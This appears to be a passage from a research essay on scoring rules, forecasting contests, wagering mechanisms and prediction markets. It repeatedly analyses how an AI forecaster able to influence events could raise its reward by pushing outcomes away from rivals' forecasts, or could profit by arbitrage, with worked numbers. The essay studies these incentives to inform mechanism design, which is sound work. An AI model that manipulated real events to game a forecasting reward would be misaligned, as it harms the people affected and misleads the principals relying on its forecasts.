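Multiplying a proper score by a fixed positive number keeps honesty the best policy, but multiplying it by something that varies with the outcome changes how much each outcome matters to the forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing by the forecasters' total score fails for this reason. In their example, two forecasters compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total score. Each score is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens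 and 0 if it doesn't. The first forecaster believes 50% and the second reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the second scores zero and the first is sure to win, so the first forecaster's report only matters if the event happens. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises the first forecaster's chance of winning from about 71% to 74%, and reports closer to 100% raise it further.

Rivals' forecasts can cause the same problem when they determine the size of a score. Witkowski and colleagues examine a published mechanism that multiplies each forecaster's score by a factor that rises with other forecasters' reports. Those reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so scores count for more in that case. An expert who thinks the event has an 80% chance, and who competes with three less reliable forecasters, does best by reporting 84.3%. Dividing scores by anything that depends on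 outcomes carries the same risk. Some methods for training AI models do this when they divide by the spread of scores within a group.

Skill scores distort forecasts less when they cover many events, because a single outcome then hardly changes the total penalty in the denominator. In 1973, Murphy studied two versions of the Brier skill score, one calculated for each forecast separately and the other for a whole collection. Both were improper, but the individual version could encourage a lot of misreporting, while the collective version encouraged only a little and was approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. In the example with a 20% baseline and a belief of 50%, the best report is 5.9% for a single event, about 44.5% for each of ten independent events, and 49.6% for each of a hundred.

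Gneiting and Raftery say that skill scores of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, and they reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is an exception. They also note that Murphy's large-sample result requires independent forecasts. If a hundred events with the same baseline either all happen or all fail to happen, they amount to one event, and the best report is again 5.9%.

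A principal can avoid the distortion by dividing the forecaster's penalty by a constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the Brier skill score stays proper if the baseline's penalty is its long-run average, calculated from other data. For an event with a historical frequency of 20%, that average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the frequency comes from the outcomes being forecast, the score is proper only in the limit of many forecasts. But dividing by a constant only rescales the absolute Brier score, so a forecaster who can influence events still gains by making them more predictable.

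Meteorologists want a skill measure to give the same average score to every unskilled forecaster who repeats one forecast each day, whatever that forecast is. Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a strictly proper score can't do this if it is an average over separate forecasts. Where it rains one day in five, for example, it must give a constant 20% a higher average than a constant 50%, because 20% is the true frequency. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that honesty matters more than this equal treatment.

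### A prize for the best score

Many contests reward only the forecaster with the best score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 55% chance and knows that a rival will report 60%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster whose report is closer to the outcome wins. An honest report of 55% wins if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks has a 45% chance. A report of 65% wins if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks has a 55% chance. A forecaster who only wants to win therefore does better to report 65% than 55%, even though this worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01.

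The forecaster would have won in exactly the same case with any report above 60%, so the prize gives them no reason to choose 65% over 99%. Witkowski and colleagues prove more generally that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty the unique best policy for every belief. With one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports fixed, a forecaster's report can win in both outcomes, in neither, or in just one of them. There are only four patterns but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same pattern. With more events there are more patterns, but still finitely many.

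A winner-take-all prize also gives the forecaster a much bigger stake in the event. When the difference in Brier scores determines the payment, a report of 65% against a rival's 60% is worth 0.1 more if the event happens than if it doesn't. In a winner-take-all contest, the whole prize depends on whether the event happens. A forecaster who could influence the event would have a strong reason to make it happen, even if that made it less predictable.

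Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They find that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. One real contestant, Andrew Landgraf, won a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball by modelling his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", according to an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote.

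*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having a large number of events does not always make contestants roughly honest, and that the best forecaster may be the one who misreports. Many people had believed that contestants would be roughly honest because luck would average out over many events. But a trailing forecaster gains from risk, while a leading forecaster wants to avoid it and so reports probabilities that are too moderate.

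Suppose there are twenty independent events. One forecaster knows which outcome of each event has a 70% chance, while its rival knows nothing and always says 50%. If the informed forecaster reports 70%, it wins about 83% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If it reports 51%, it wins whenever more than half of the likelier outcomes occur, which happens about 95% of the time. Reporting 51% gives up most of the forecaster's expected lead in points but makes it more likely to finish ahead.

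Monroe and colleagues prove that such hedging can remain worthwhile for any number of events. In their model, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing. If everyone else is approximately honest, the informed forecaster does better by moving halfway toward 50%. With 32 or more events and a true probability of 90% for each, reporting 70% is strictly better than staying within about 4 points of the truth on average. But against rivals who say 50%, an honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time with 32 events, so hedging raises the chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

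They also identify a case in which two contestants will be approximately honest. Each must be quite unsure of the rival's reports and of the final difference in scores, and must think the contest is close, with a chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. A small increase in total score then raises the chance of winning by a nearly proportional amount, so maximising the chance of winning is almost the same as maximising the expected score. The bound on misreporting shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many events.

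But more events also reveal which forecaster is better, so the contest stops being close. The proof also covers only two contestants. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return in a larger field, where even a very good forecaster has to beat the luckiest of many others. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

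### Lotteries that preserve honesty

A single prize can be compatible with honesty if better forecasts buy a better chance of winning it. Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

In the lottery, the forecasters' chances of winning add up to one. Each chance rises linearly with the forecaster's relative score, so the report that maximises the expected score also maximises the chance of winning. In the contest between 55% and 60%, with scores equal to 1 minus the squared gap, the first forecaster expects a 50.125% chance of winning by reporting 55% and a 49.625% chance by reporting 65%. Honesty is now the better choice, but the winner is close to random. For multiple events, the lottery uses average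 relative scores, and honesty remains best even if the events are correlated.

The small differences are hard to avoid. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, any honest contest that picks the more accurate forecaster more often than a suitably scaled ELF in one case must favour the less accurate one in another. The theorem assumes that the contest treats forecasters alike and that their chances of winning change smoothly with their reports. ELF can't use the log score, because penalties without a limit could make a forecaster's chance of winning negative.

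A variant called I-ELF holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that it picks the most accurate forecaster approaches one. Honesty is best if learning about one event, or about the rivals' forecasts of it, wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the other events. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extend this to a principal who chooses which forecaster to follow in each of many rounds. Forecasters who want to be chosen in later rounds still do best by being honest, and the principal's average shortfall against the best forecaster shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the forecasters' beliefs are settled before the first round, so it doesn't cover forecasters who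 can influence events.

Lotteries also work for forecasters with different attitudes to risk. The standard argument for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters maximise their expected score, but a risk-averse forecaster who is paid by score may prefer a safer report. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the forecaster values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same. Someone who believes 70% will then report about 62%, because a report nearer 50% makes the two possible payments more equal. With a relative score, the safe choice is to copy the baseline and receive zero, so risk aversion pulls reports toward the baseline rather than 50%. In a lottery for one prize, each forecaster either wins or loses, so anyone who prefers to win, risk-averse or not, will want the highest chance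 of winning.

None of this removes the incentive to influence events. In an ELF lottery, an honest forecaster's expected advantage is still proportional to D(q, r), averaged over the rivals, so the forecaster can raise its chance of winning by pushing the event's probability away from the rivals' forecasts.

Lotteries also need many more events than ordinary contests to find a good winner. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Frongillo and others in which the number of events needed grows like log n for an ordinary contest with n honest forecasters and like n log n for the lottery. With a hundred forecasters, the lottery may need about a hundred times as many events. Frongillo and others proposed a compromise that adds noise to the choice of winner and needs about log n events, but it makes forecasters only approximately honest. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues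 know, nobody has used either mechanism in a significant competition. They think one important reason is that organisers don't want chance to decide the winner.

### Scoring against the best peers

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a contest without a lottery, called WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd). They attribute much of the dishonesty in ordinary contests to the noise in outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly, although the forecast was nearly perfect. WOMAC replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability. For each forecaster and each question, it uses the results on the other questions to find the best way to combine the other forecasters' predictions. It then penalises the forecaster by the squared distance from that combination. The version they prefer takes a simple average of the most accurate peers'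 predictions, and averaging roughly the top 5% worked best.

Researchers tested WOMAC on data from two past forecasting competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. For each sample size, they drew 150 random sets of questions, scored everyone by both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, and compared the results with ordinary squared errors on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted those errors better than ordinary scores did. This is good evidence that WOMAC can identify skilled forecasters from fewer questions, but past data can't show how people would behave if WOMAC decided the prize.

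The theoretical case for honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in an ideal contest that scores forecasters against the true probability, under fairly strong assumptions about the forecasters' information. They don't prove this for WOMAC, but argue that forecasters have little reason to guess what their peers will say, because the mechanism picks peers for their accuracy. That is plausible if many forecasters have information of similar quality, but it fails for a forecaster who knows something the others don't. If the best peers say 60% and one forecaster has learned that the event is certain, honestly reporting 100% adds a penalty of 0.16 that the forecaster could avoid by reporting 60%. An oracle that understands its own influence better than its peers do would be in this position.

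### How AI benchmarks compare forecasters

Forecasting platforms mostly use subtraction. Metaculus has a baseline score and a peer score. Mantic's *Background* gives the baseline score for a yes-or-no question as 100 times the base-2 logarithm of p/0.5, where p is the probability given to what happened. This compares the forecast with chance, and it is the log score rescaled, with a constant added. The peer score subtracts an average of the forecasters' scores on the same question from each forecaster's own score. As Metaculus explained when it introduced the two scores, the peer score is positive for those who did better than the others and negative for those who did worse.

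*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares AI agents with a prediction market. Its Alpha Score is the market's squared error minus the agent's. If the market price implies 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market always scores zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the Alpha Score from the meteorologists' skill score but use a difference instead of a ratio, which keeps it strictly proper.

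By the baseline identity, an honest agent's expected Alpha Score is the squared gap between the true probability and the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a benchmark needs about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02. Even a perfect forecaster could have that advantage only if the market were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points. An agent with some power over events could also raise its expected score by making the market wrong. The agents submit encrypted forecasts, which prevents them from copying each other before the deadline but doesn't stop them from influencing the event.

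Subtraction can also affect which questions forecasters answer. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Scoring Rules* notes that comparing forecasters with the community's average encourages them to forecast only where they think they know more than the community. This follows from the baseline identity, since the expected score is negative if the forecaster is likely to be further from the truth than the baseline is. A principal who wants forecasts on every question therefore has to require them or pay forecasters to participate.

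A proper relative score doesn't keep forecasters honest if they care about their position on a leaderboard. When everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the same baseline from every total leaves the ranking unchanged, so a prize for first place creates the same incentives as it would under the original scores. Metaculus gives medals to the top performers in its tournaments, and AI developers have reason to want their models to come first.

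The election benchmark that Paleka and colleagues warn about has this problem. Against nine equally skilled, honest systems, one that bets everything on a single candidate might come first about half the time, while an honest system in its place would have a one-in-ten chance. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't help, because the answers all depend on who wins. I-ELF's guarantee of honesty doesn't cover correlated questions. ELF's does, but with ten systems, even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 20% chance of winning.

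## What do weighted-score wagering mechanisms reward?

Paying forecasters by a proper score costs the principal money. The zero-sum rule described earlier avoids this cost because the less accurate forecasters pay the more accurate ones. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) designed this rule for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. Weighted-score wagering extends it by letting each forecaster choose how much money to risk. Like other relative scores based on subtraction, it keeps honesty the best policy for forecasters who can't affect the event, but it rewards those who can affect it for moving its probability away from their rivals' forecasts.

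### Letting forecasters choose their wagers

Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, everyone faces the same possible loss, and people can gain by entering under several names. Suppose three forecasters report 50%, 60% and 70%, and the true chance is 70%. Under the Brier score, the third expects to earn 0.025, the average of their expected leads over the other two (0.04 and 0.01). If they enter twice with the same forecast, they expect to earn about 0.017 from each entry, or 0.033 in total. Adding more false names moves the total closer to 0.05.

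Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, adapted the rule to unequal wagers, but honesty was then no longer the best policy. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, found a version that keeps it. Each player i reports a forecast p_i and puts a wager w_i into a common pot. Once the outcome x is known, the principal grades every forecast with a strictly proper rule whose scores lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared gap. The principal then averages the scores, weighting each by the player's wager. Player i gets the wager back, plus or minus

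w_i × (S(p_i, x) − weighted average score).

With three wagers of 1, the net payouts in the example are as follows.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.083 | +0.117 |
| 60% | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| 70% | +0.077 | −0.123 |

Each column adds up to zero. Nobody can lose more than their wager, because no score is more than 1 below the average.

The payouts are the same as if every pair of players settled up separately, with player j paying player i the difference between their scores (i's score minus j's) times w_i w_j / W, where W is the total amount wagered. False names therefore no longer help. If a player splits a wager of 1 into two wagers of 0.5, each entry receives half as much from each rival, and no money passes between the two entries.

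### Seven properties and one formula

Lambert and colleagues list seven properties that a wagering mechanism should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Budget balance | Payouts add up to the money wagered, so the principal neither gains nor loses. |
| Anonymity | Payouts don't depend on who the players are. |
| Truthfulness (incentive compatibility) | Whatever the others do, an honest report gives a player the highest expected payout. |
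| Normality | A change of report that raises a player's own expected payout never raises anyone else's. |
| Sybilproofness | Players with the same forecast gain nothing by splitting, merging or transferring their wagers. |
| Individual rationality | By their own beliefs, players never expect to lose money if they report honestly. |
| Monotonicity | A larger wager increases an expected gain and also increases an expected loss. |

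Weighted-score wagering has all seven properties. Lambert and colleagues also prove that the first five determine the formula, provided that payouts change smoothly with the reports. The designer can choose only the strictly proper scoring rule, which may vary with the total amount wagered. In the simpler setting without wagers, only Kilgour and Gerchak's rule has the first four properties.

The main step of the proof shows that payouts must be sums of separate scores. Suppose two players, A and B, have different beliefs. Under A's belief, an honest report from A gives A the highest expected payout, by truthfulness, and everyone else the lowest, by normality. A tiny change from that report therefore leaves every expected payout unchanged, whatever B reports. If B's report altered the effect of A's report on someone's payout, this interaction would have one value if the event happens and another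 if it doesn't, and the two would have to average zero under A's belief. Swapping the players shows that they would also have to average zero under B's belief. Two numbers can average zero under two different probabilities only if both are zero, so there is no interaction.

Each payout is therefore a sum of terms that each depend on one report. Truthfulness and normality make these terms proper scores, anonymity makes the scoring rule the same for every player, and budget balance fixes the weight on the rivals' scores. Sybilproofness extends the formula to unequal wagers, because a player who wagers 3 must receive the same total as three players who each wager 1 on the same forecast.

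*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) adds a stricter requirement, that a player's expected payout rise whenever the forecast gets closer, in percentage points, to the true probability. Only the Brier score satisfies this, so the designer can't choose another scoring rule. If payouts must also be independent of the currency, the mechanism is unique up to a constant that scales all the bets down.

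A player can never win more than the wager, and usually wins or loses far less. In the example, the biggest possible loss is about 12% of the wager. Lambert and colleagues considered dividing the whole pot in proportion to wager times score. This allows much larger winnings, but a player's own score then also affects the divisor, so honesty is no longer exactly optimal. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) turns the payouts into lottery tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket takes the entire pot. This raises the stakes without changing anyone's expected payout, so any incentive to influence the event also stays the same.

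### The honest forecaster's expected payout

Suppose that player i reports the true probability q, and so expects to outscore player j by D(q, p_j). Adding up the payments from all the rivals gives an expected payout of

(w_i/W) Σ_j w_j D(q, p_j).

The sum can include player i, whose own divergence is zero. If everyone reports the true probability, the whole payout is zero.

If three forecasters each wager 1 and two of them report 50% and 60%, a third who knows the chance is 70% and reports it expects to gain (0.04 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.017. Now suppose the third forecaster is an AI that can change the event's probability and then report the new figure, while its rivals' forecasts stay the same.

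| True chance, reported honestly | Expected Brier score | Expected payout from wagering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.160 | 0.083 |
| 50% | −0.250 | 0.003 |
| 55% | −0.248 | 0.002 |
| 70% | −0.210 | 0.017 |
| 90% | −0.090 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.137 |

The AI earns five times as much if it raises the event's probability from 70% to 90%. It earns the same if it lowers the probability to 20%, because 20% and 90% are equally far from the rivals' average of 55%. Under the absolute Brier score, it would prefer 90%. The mechanism therefore changes which outcomes the AI prefers but does not make it indifferent between them.

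This follows from truthfulness alone, so a designer can't avoid it by giving up budget balance, anonymity or any of the other properties. With the rivals' reports and all the wagers fixed, a truthful mechanism is a strictly proper scoring rule for player i, so the player's expected payout from reporting honestly is strictly convex in the event's probability.

The AI may also have a reason to misreport, as it does against a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, where its single accurate forecast is 60%, it would report 63.75% if its rivals averaged 55%.

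The AI's profits come out of its rivals' wagers. If it moves the event's probability to 90%, the player who said 50% loses about 0.077 on average. Individual rationality doesn't prevent this, because it means only that players don't expect to lose by their own beliefs, and these players have not foreseen what the AI will do. If they had, they would all have said 90%, and every payout would be zero. But if a mechanism pays nothing when everyone is right, players have no reason to spend money on research.

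A principal can add a subsidy to attract forecasters. In one method from the 2014 paper, the principal joins as a player, with a forecast and a deposit, and pays whoever is more accurate. But this gives the AI one more rival forecast to push the event away from. If the principal forecasts 50%, the subsidy rewards the AI for making the event more predictable, just as the absolute Brier score does.

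### Players who never change their minds

In the three-player example, each player expects to profit, given their own beliefs. The 50% and 70% forecasters each expect about 0.017, and the 60% forecaster expects about 0.007. Together they expect about 0.04 from a game whose payouts always add up to zero. A player who noticed this might wonder what the others know. If rational players start from the same prior beliefs, and all know this about one another, Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem implies that they won't bet against each other.

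Lambert and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming immutable beliefs, meaning that players don't revise their probabilities in response to what others do. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) defends the assumption as closer to reality than the opposite extreme, because people on betting and trading platforms disagree all the time. The paper also describes an online advertising exchange where companies' algorithms bet on whether a user will respond to an ad. The betting has to finish within milliseconds, so a single round of bets is more practical than a continuous market.

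The 2014 paper also analyses players who do learn from each other, and finds that they misreport slightly. In a player's payoff, their own score is multiplied by w_i(1 − w_i/W), which is larger when the pot is larger. If a large pot suggests that the event is more likely or less likely to happen, the player gains on average by shifting their forecast in that direction.

In the paper's example, an uninformed player bets 1 for fun and a perfectly informed player bets 10. A third player bets 10 if they learn for certain that the event won't happen, and otherwise stays out. A pot of 21 rather than 11 therefore means that the event won't happen. The uninformed player believes 50% but does best to report about 49.4%. More generally, the gap between a player's report and belief is at most their expected share of the pot divided by one minus that share. For someone who expects to contribute a tenth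 of the pot, the limit is about 11 percentage points, but it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of players.

### A profit without knowledge

In the table of payouts, the player who reported 60% wins 0.007 whether or not the event happens. This player could have known nothing about the event and reported the average of the other two forecasts, 50% and 70%. Chen and colleagues show that every weighted-score mechanism with a differentiable scoring rule allows arbitrage (a profit without risk) whenever a player's rivals disagree with each other. With rivals at 50% and 70%, a player who reports anything between about 58.8% and 60.8% profits either way. With rivals at 10% and 90%, that range widens to 36% to 64%, and a player who wagers 1 and reports 50% is sure to win about 0.107.

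The profit comes about because the Brier score is curved. The average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average, by an amount equal to their variance. Chun and Shachter used similar reasoning in 2011 to show that colluding forecasters can profit from a shared report.

Weighted-score wagering mechanisms are truthful even though they allow arbitrage. A player who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to earn more by reporting 70% than by choosing a report that guarantees a profit, but risks a loss. Players usually can't find the reports that guarantee a profit, because they bet without seeing each other's forecasts. An AI that could predict its rivals' reports could find them, and would then earn money without contributing any information about the event.

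Chen and colleagues remove the opportunity by changing what the player has to beat. In the Brier version of their mechanism, the principal first averages the rivals' forecasts, weighted by their wagers, and then scores that average as a single forecast. If r is this average, player i receives

(w_i(W − w_i)/W) × (S(p_i, x) − S(r, x)).

Player i still does best by reporting honestly because r doesn't depend on player i's report. Copying the average now earns zero. The principal keeps the money that arbitrage could have claimed, which is 0.01 in the three-player example, whatever the outcome.

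The repaired mechanism no longer satisfies normality. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three players wager equal amounts and forecast 10%, 40% and 70%. The middle player's forecast equals the average of the other two, so that player earns nothing. If the player at 10% switches to 40%, the rivals' average rises to 55%, and the middle player now expects a profit even though, by that player's own beliefs, a rival has become more accurate.

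The repair changes almost nothing for an AI that can influence the event. It subtracts a constant from the honest player's expected payout, the part due to disagreement among the rivals, so the AI gains as much as before from influencing the event. With rivals forecasting 50% and 60%, the AI expects 0.015 instead of 0.017 when the chance of the event is 70%, and 0.082 instead of 0.083 when it is 90%.

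### Wagers for language models

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) adapts wagering to a platform that combines forecasts from several language models. Each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the platform averages the forecasts using the wagers as weights. Ordinary weighted-score wagering is poorly suited to this because the wagers don't show how large a model's advantage is. A model does best to wager the maximum if it expects to beat the others and nothing if it expects to do worse.

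Their mechanism, WALLA, pays model i

w_i × (S(p_i, x) − b − c·w_i).

The baseline b is a score calculated only from the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive constant that the platform chooses. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager.

This formula removes the need to assume immutable beliefs. The model's report affects only its own score, which is multiplied by w_i, a number the model chose itself. The size of the pot no longer matters, so it can't distort the report even if it is correlated with the event. If a model learns something from its rivals' forecasts, it should report its revised belief. Luo and colleagues can therefore prove that honesty is best under any beliefs, but the proof still assumes that the report doesn't change the event.

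The charge gives each model a reason to choose a moderate wager. If a model expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected profit from wagering w is A·w − c·w², which is highest when w = A/(2c). The best wager is therefore proportional to the expected advantage. A model that expects no advantage wagers nothing, so its forecast doesn't count toward the average. The rule holds even for a poor forecast, so a developer can train a model to wager well without changing its forecasts. Luo and colleagues trained models this way, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from centrally controlled methods.

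In the older mechanism, payouts cancel because the average that each player has to beat includes the player's own score. When the baseline leaves that score out, payouts generally don't cancel, so exact budget balance is not guaranteed. Suppose two models wager 0.3 and 0.1, and the first outscores the second by 0.4. Before the charge, the first wins 0.12 and the second loses 0.04. With c at one half, the charges bring in 0.05, so the platform has to pay the remaining 0.03. For scores between 0 and 1, the platform never loses more than 1/(4c) on a question, however many models take part. Doubling c halves this limit, but it also halves the best wager for a given expected advantage.

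Luo and colleagues offer two baselines, which present the same choice as before between normality and freedom from arbitrage. WALLA I averages the other models' scores, so it satisfies normality but allows arbitrage. WALLA II scores the average of the other models' forecasts, which rules out arbitrage but violates normality.

WALLA can increase the reward for influencing events, because a model can raise its wager along with its advantage. At the best wager, the expected profit is A²/(4c), where A is the advantage. Take WALLA I with c at one half, and rivals who wager equal amounts on forecasts of 50% and 60%. An honest AI that knows the chance is 70% has an expected advantage of 0.025, wagers 0.025 and expects to earn about 0.0003. If it can move the event's chance to 90%, its advantage and wager rise to 0.125, and its expected profit rises 25-fold to about 0.008. In the older mechanism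 with fixed wagers, the same move multiplied the profit by five. The larger wager also gives the AI's forecast more weight in the platform's average, and so more influence over anyone who acts on that average.

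## Do market scoring rules remove the incentive to push outcomes?

Wagering mechanisms collect all the forecasts at once, so nobody can learn from the others before reporting. A prediction market lets traders respond to each other, but trading may never start. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves don't, nobody will take the other side of the bet. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to solve this problem. A sponsor pays for accuracy, and traders take turns improving a single public forecast. But the sponsor's payments also reward traders for pushing the event's actual probability away from the market's opening forecast.

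### One forecast, many traders

The sponsor chooses an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast at any time. A trader who changes it from r to p receives

S(p, x) − S(r, x)

once the outcome x has occurred, where S is a strictly proper scoring rule. Each trader collects the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the one they replaced. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls such rules "sequentially shared scoring rules".

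Market scoring rules usually use the log score multiplied by a constant b, which sets the size of the bets. Suppose the market opens at 50%, Alice raises the forecast to 60%, and Bob raises it to 80%, which is the true chance.

| Trade | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 50% to 60% | +0.182b | −0.223b | 0.101b |
| Bob, 60% to 80% | +0.288b | −0.693b | 0.092b |
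| Total | +0.470b | −0.916b | 0.193b |

Alice receives the score of the 60% forecast and Bob pays it, so it cancels from the total. The same happens to every forecast between the first and the last. However many people trade, the payments add up to

S(last forecast, x) − S(opening forecast, x).

The sponsor therefore pays only for the improvement in score from the opening forecast to the last one, and makes money if the last one scores worse. If there are n outcomes and the opening forecast gives each a probability of 1/n, the sponsor loses most when the last forecast gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. The loss is then b ln 1 − b ln(1/n), or b ln n. For a yes-or-no event and a b of $100, that is about $69.

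Traders don't need to know any of this to take part. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the rule is equivalent to an automated dealer that always offers to buy and sell contracts. With b at $100, a trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 80% is in effect paying about $92 for 139 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. The price of a contract rises from 50 to 80 cents during the purchase.

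### What the sponsor's money rewards

Consider a trader who replaces the forecast r and won't trade again. The trader can't change the score of r, so the argument for subtracting a rival's score applies. Honesty is best if the trader can't affect the event, and an honest report of the true probability q earns D(q, r) on average. Under the log rule this is

b × [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))].

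If the market opens at 50% and the event's true chance is 80%, a single honest trader expects to earn about 0.19b. If the trader can push the chance to 95% and then report 95%, the expected payment rises to about 0.49b. Alice and Bob would share the same 0.49b if the chance moved to 95% and Bob's last forecast matched it. A 50% forecast earns the same log score whatever happens, so the traders as a group receive the absolute log score plus a constant. Their joint incentive to make the event predictable is therefore the same under the market scoring rule as under the absolute log score.

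Competition only affects who gets the money. If everyone knows that the chance will be 95%, the first trader moves the forecast there and expects to earn the whole 0.49b. Later traders expect nothing. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, describe trading on shared information as a race for this reason. But a late trader can still profit by changing the event's chance in a way the others haven't foreseen. If the forecast has already reached 80%, pushing the chance to 95% earns about 0.09b on average.

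Hanson advises sponsors to open with their own best estimate, because this minimises their expected payment. The advice can backfire when traders influence the event, because an opening forecast based on past rates rewards unusual outcomes, just as a historical baseline does. In the bank run example, a sponsor who opens at 2% expects to pay at most about 0.1b per bank if 2% is right. But traders expect to earn 3.2b in total if they settle on an accurate forecast of 90%, compared with 0.08b for an accurate forecast of 10%.

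If no sponsor subsidizes the market, equally well-informed traders all receive zero, as they do in a wagering mechanism. They therefore have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, or to care which of two plans a principal adopts after reading their forecasts. With a subsidy, if the market opens at 50% for both plans and the true chances of success are 80% and 95%, traders prefer that the principal adopt the second plan, and they would like a plan with a 5% chance of success just as much.

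But the no-trade theorem also applies to an unsubsidised market, so rational traders have little reason to enter one. This was part of Hanson's case for a subsidy. A sponsor can't adjust b to reward information without also rewarding influence over the outcome, because both rewards are proportional to b.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that the largest prediction markets today, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with sellers instead of using an automated dealer. These markets are still subsidized in practice, because people who bet for fun or on poor information lose money on average, and their losses attract informed traders much as a sponsor's payments would. Those losses can also reward traders who influence the outcome. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found signs that holders of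 Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts were moving the Bitcoin price just before settlement, until Polymarket began to settle on a 60-second average.

### When every trader is small

A trader with little influence over the public forecast gains little by exaggerating to push the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which everyone reports at once and the public forecast is the average of the reports, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The event's probability depends on this forecast. A trader with 1% of the capital who exaggerates by ten percentage points moves the public forecast by only a tenth of a point, but incurs the full penalty for a ten-point error.

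In equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing only their own report. A trader's report can then differ from the true probability by at most the limit for a lone forecaster multiplied by the trader's share of the capital. With the Brier score and an influence of 0.3, that limit is 15 points for a lone forecaster, so it is 0.15 points for a trader with a 1% share. If all the shares are small enough, every report and the public forecast are close to a fixed point.

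In the model, each trader receives an absolute score. Subtracting the score of an earlier forecast changes how much exaggeration maximizes the score of a trader with any influence, although Oesterheld and colleagues remark that it makes no difference. Their remark is exactly true only for a trader with no influence. The effect still fades as the traders get smaller. The table uses the earlier example, in which 60% is the only accurate forecast and the influence is 0.3. The traders have equal shares, and each receives a Brier score minus that of the opening forecast.

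| Number of traders | Public forecast, opening at 50% | Public forecast, opening at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 60.04% | 60.17% |

Small traders also can't choose which of several fixed points the market reaches. In the bank run example, a trader who expects everyone else to forecast 10% does best to forecast about 10%, and one who expects them to forecast 90% does best to forecast about 90%. They might all earn more at the other forecast, but none can move the market there alone. Their expectations about each other determine the outcome, which may still be a bank run.

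Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, prove a related result for companies such as video platforms. A platform can predict its users better by learning how they behave or by steering them toward more predictable behaviour. A firm gains little from steering if it has little performative power, which is the largest average change it can cause in its users' data by changing its algorithm. In the paper's model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms that offer interchangeable services can have none.

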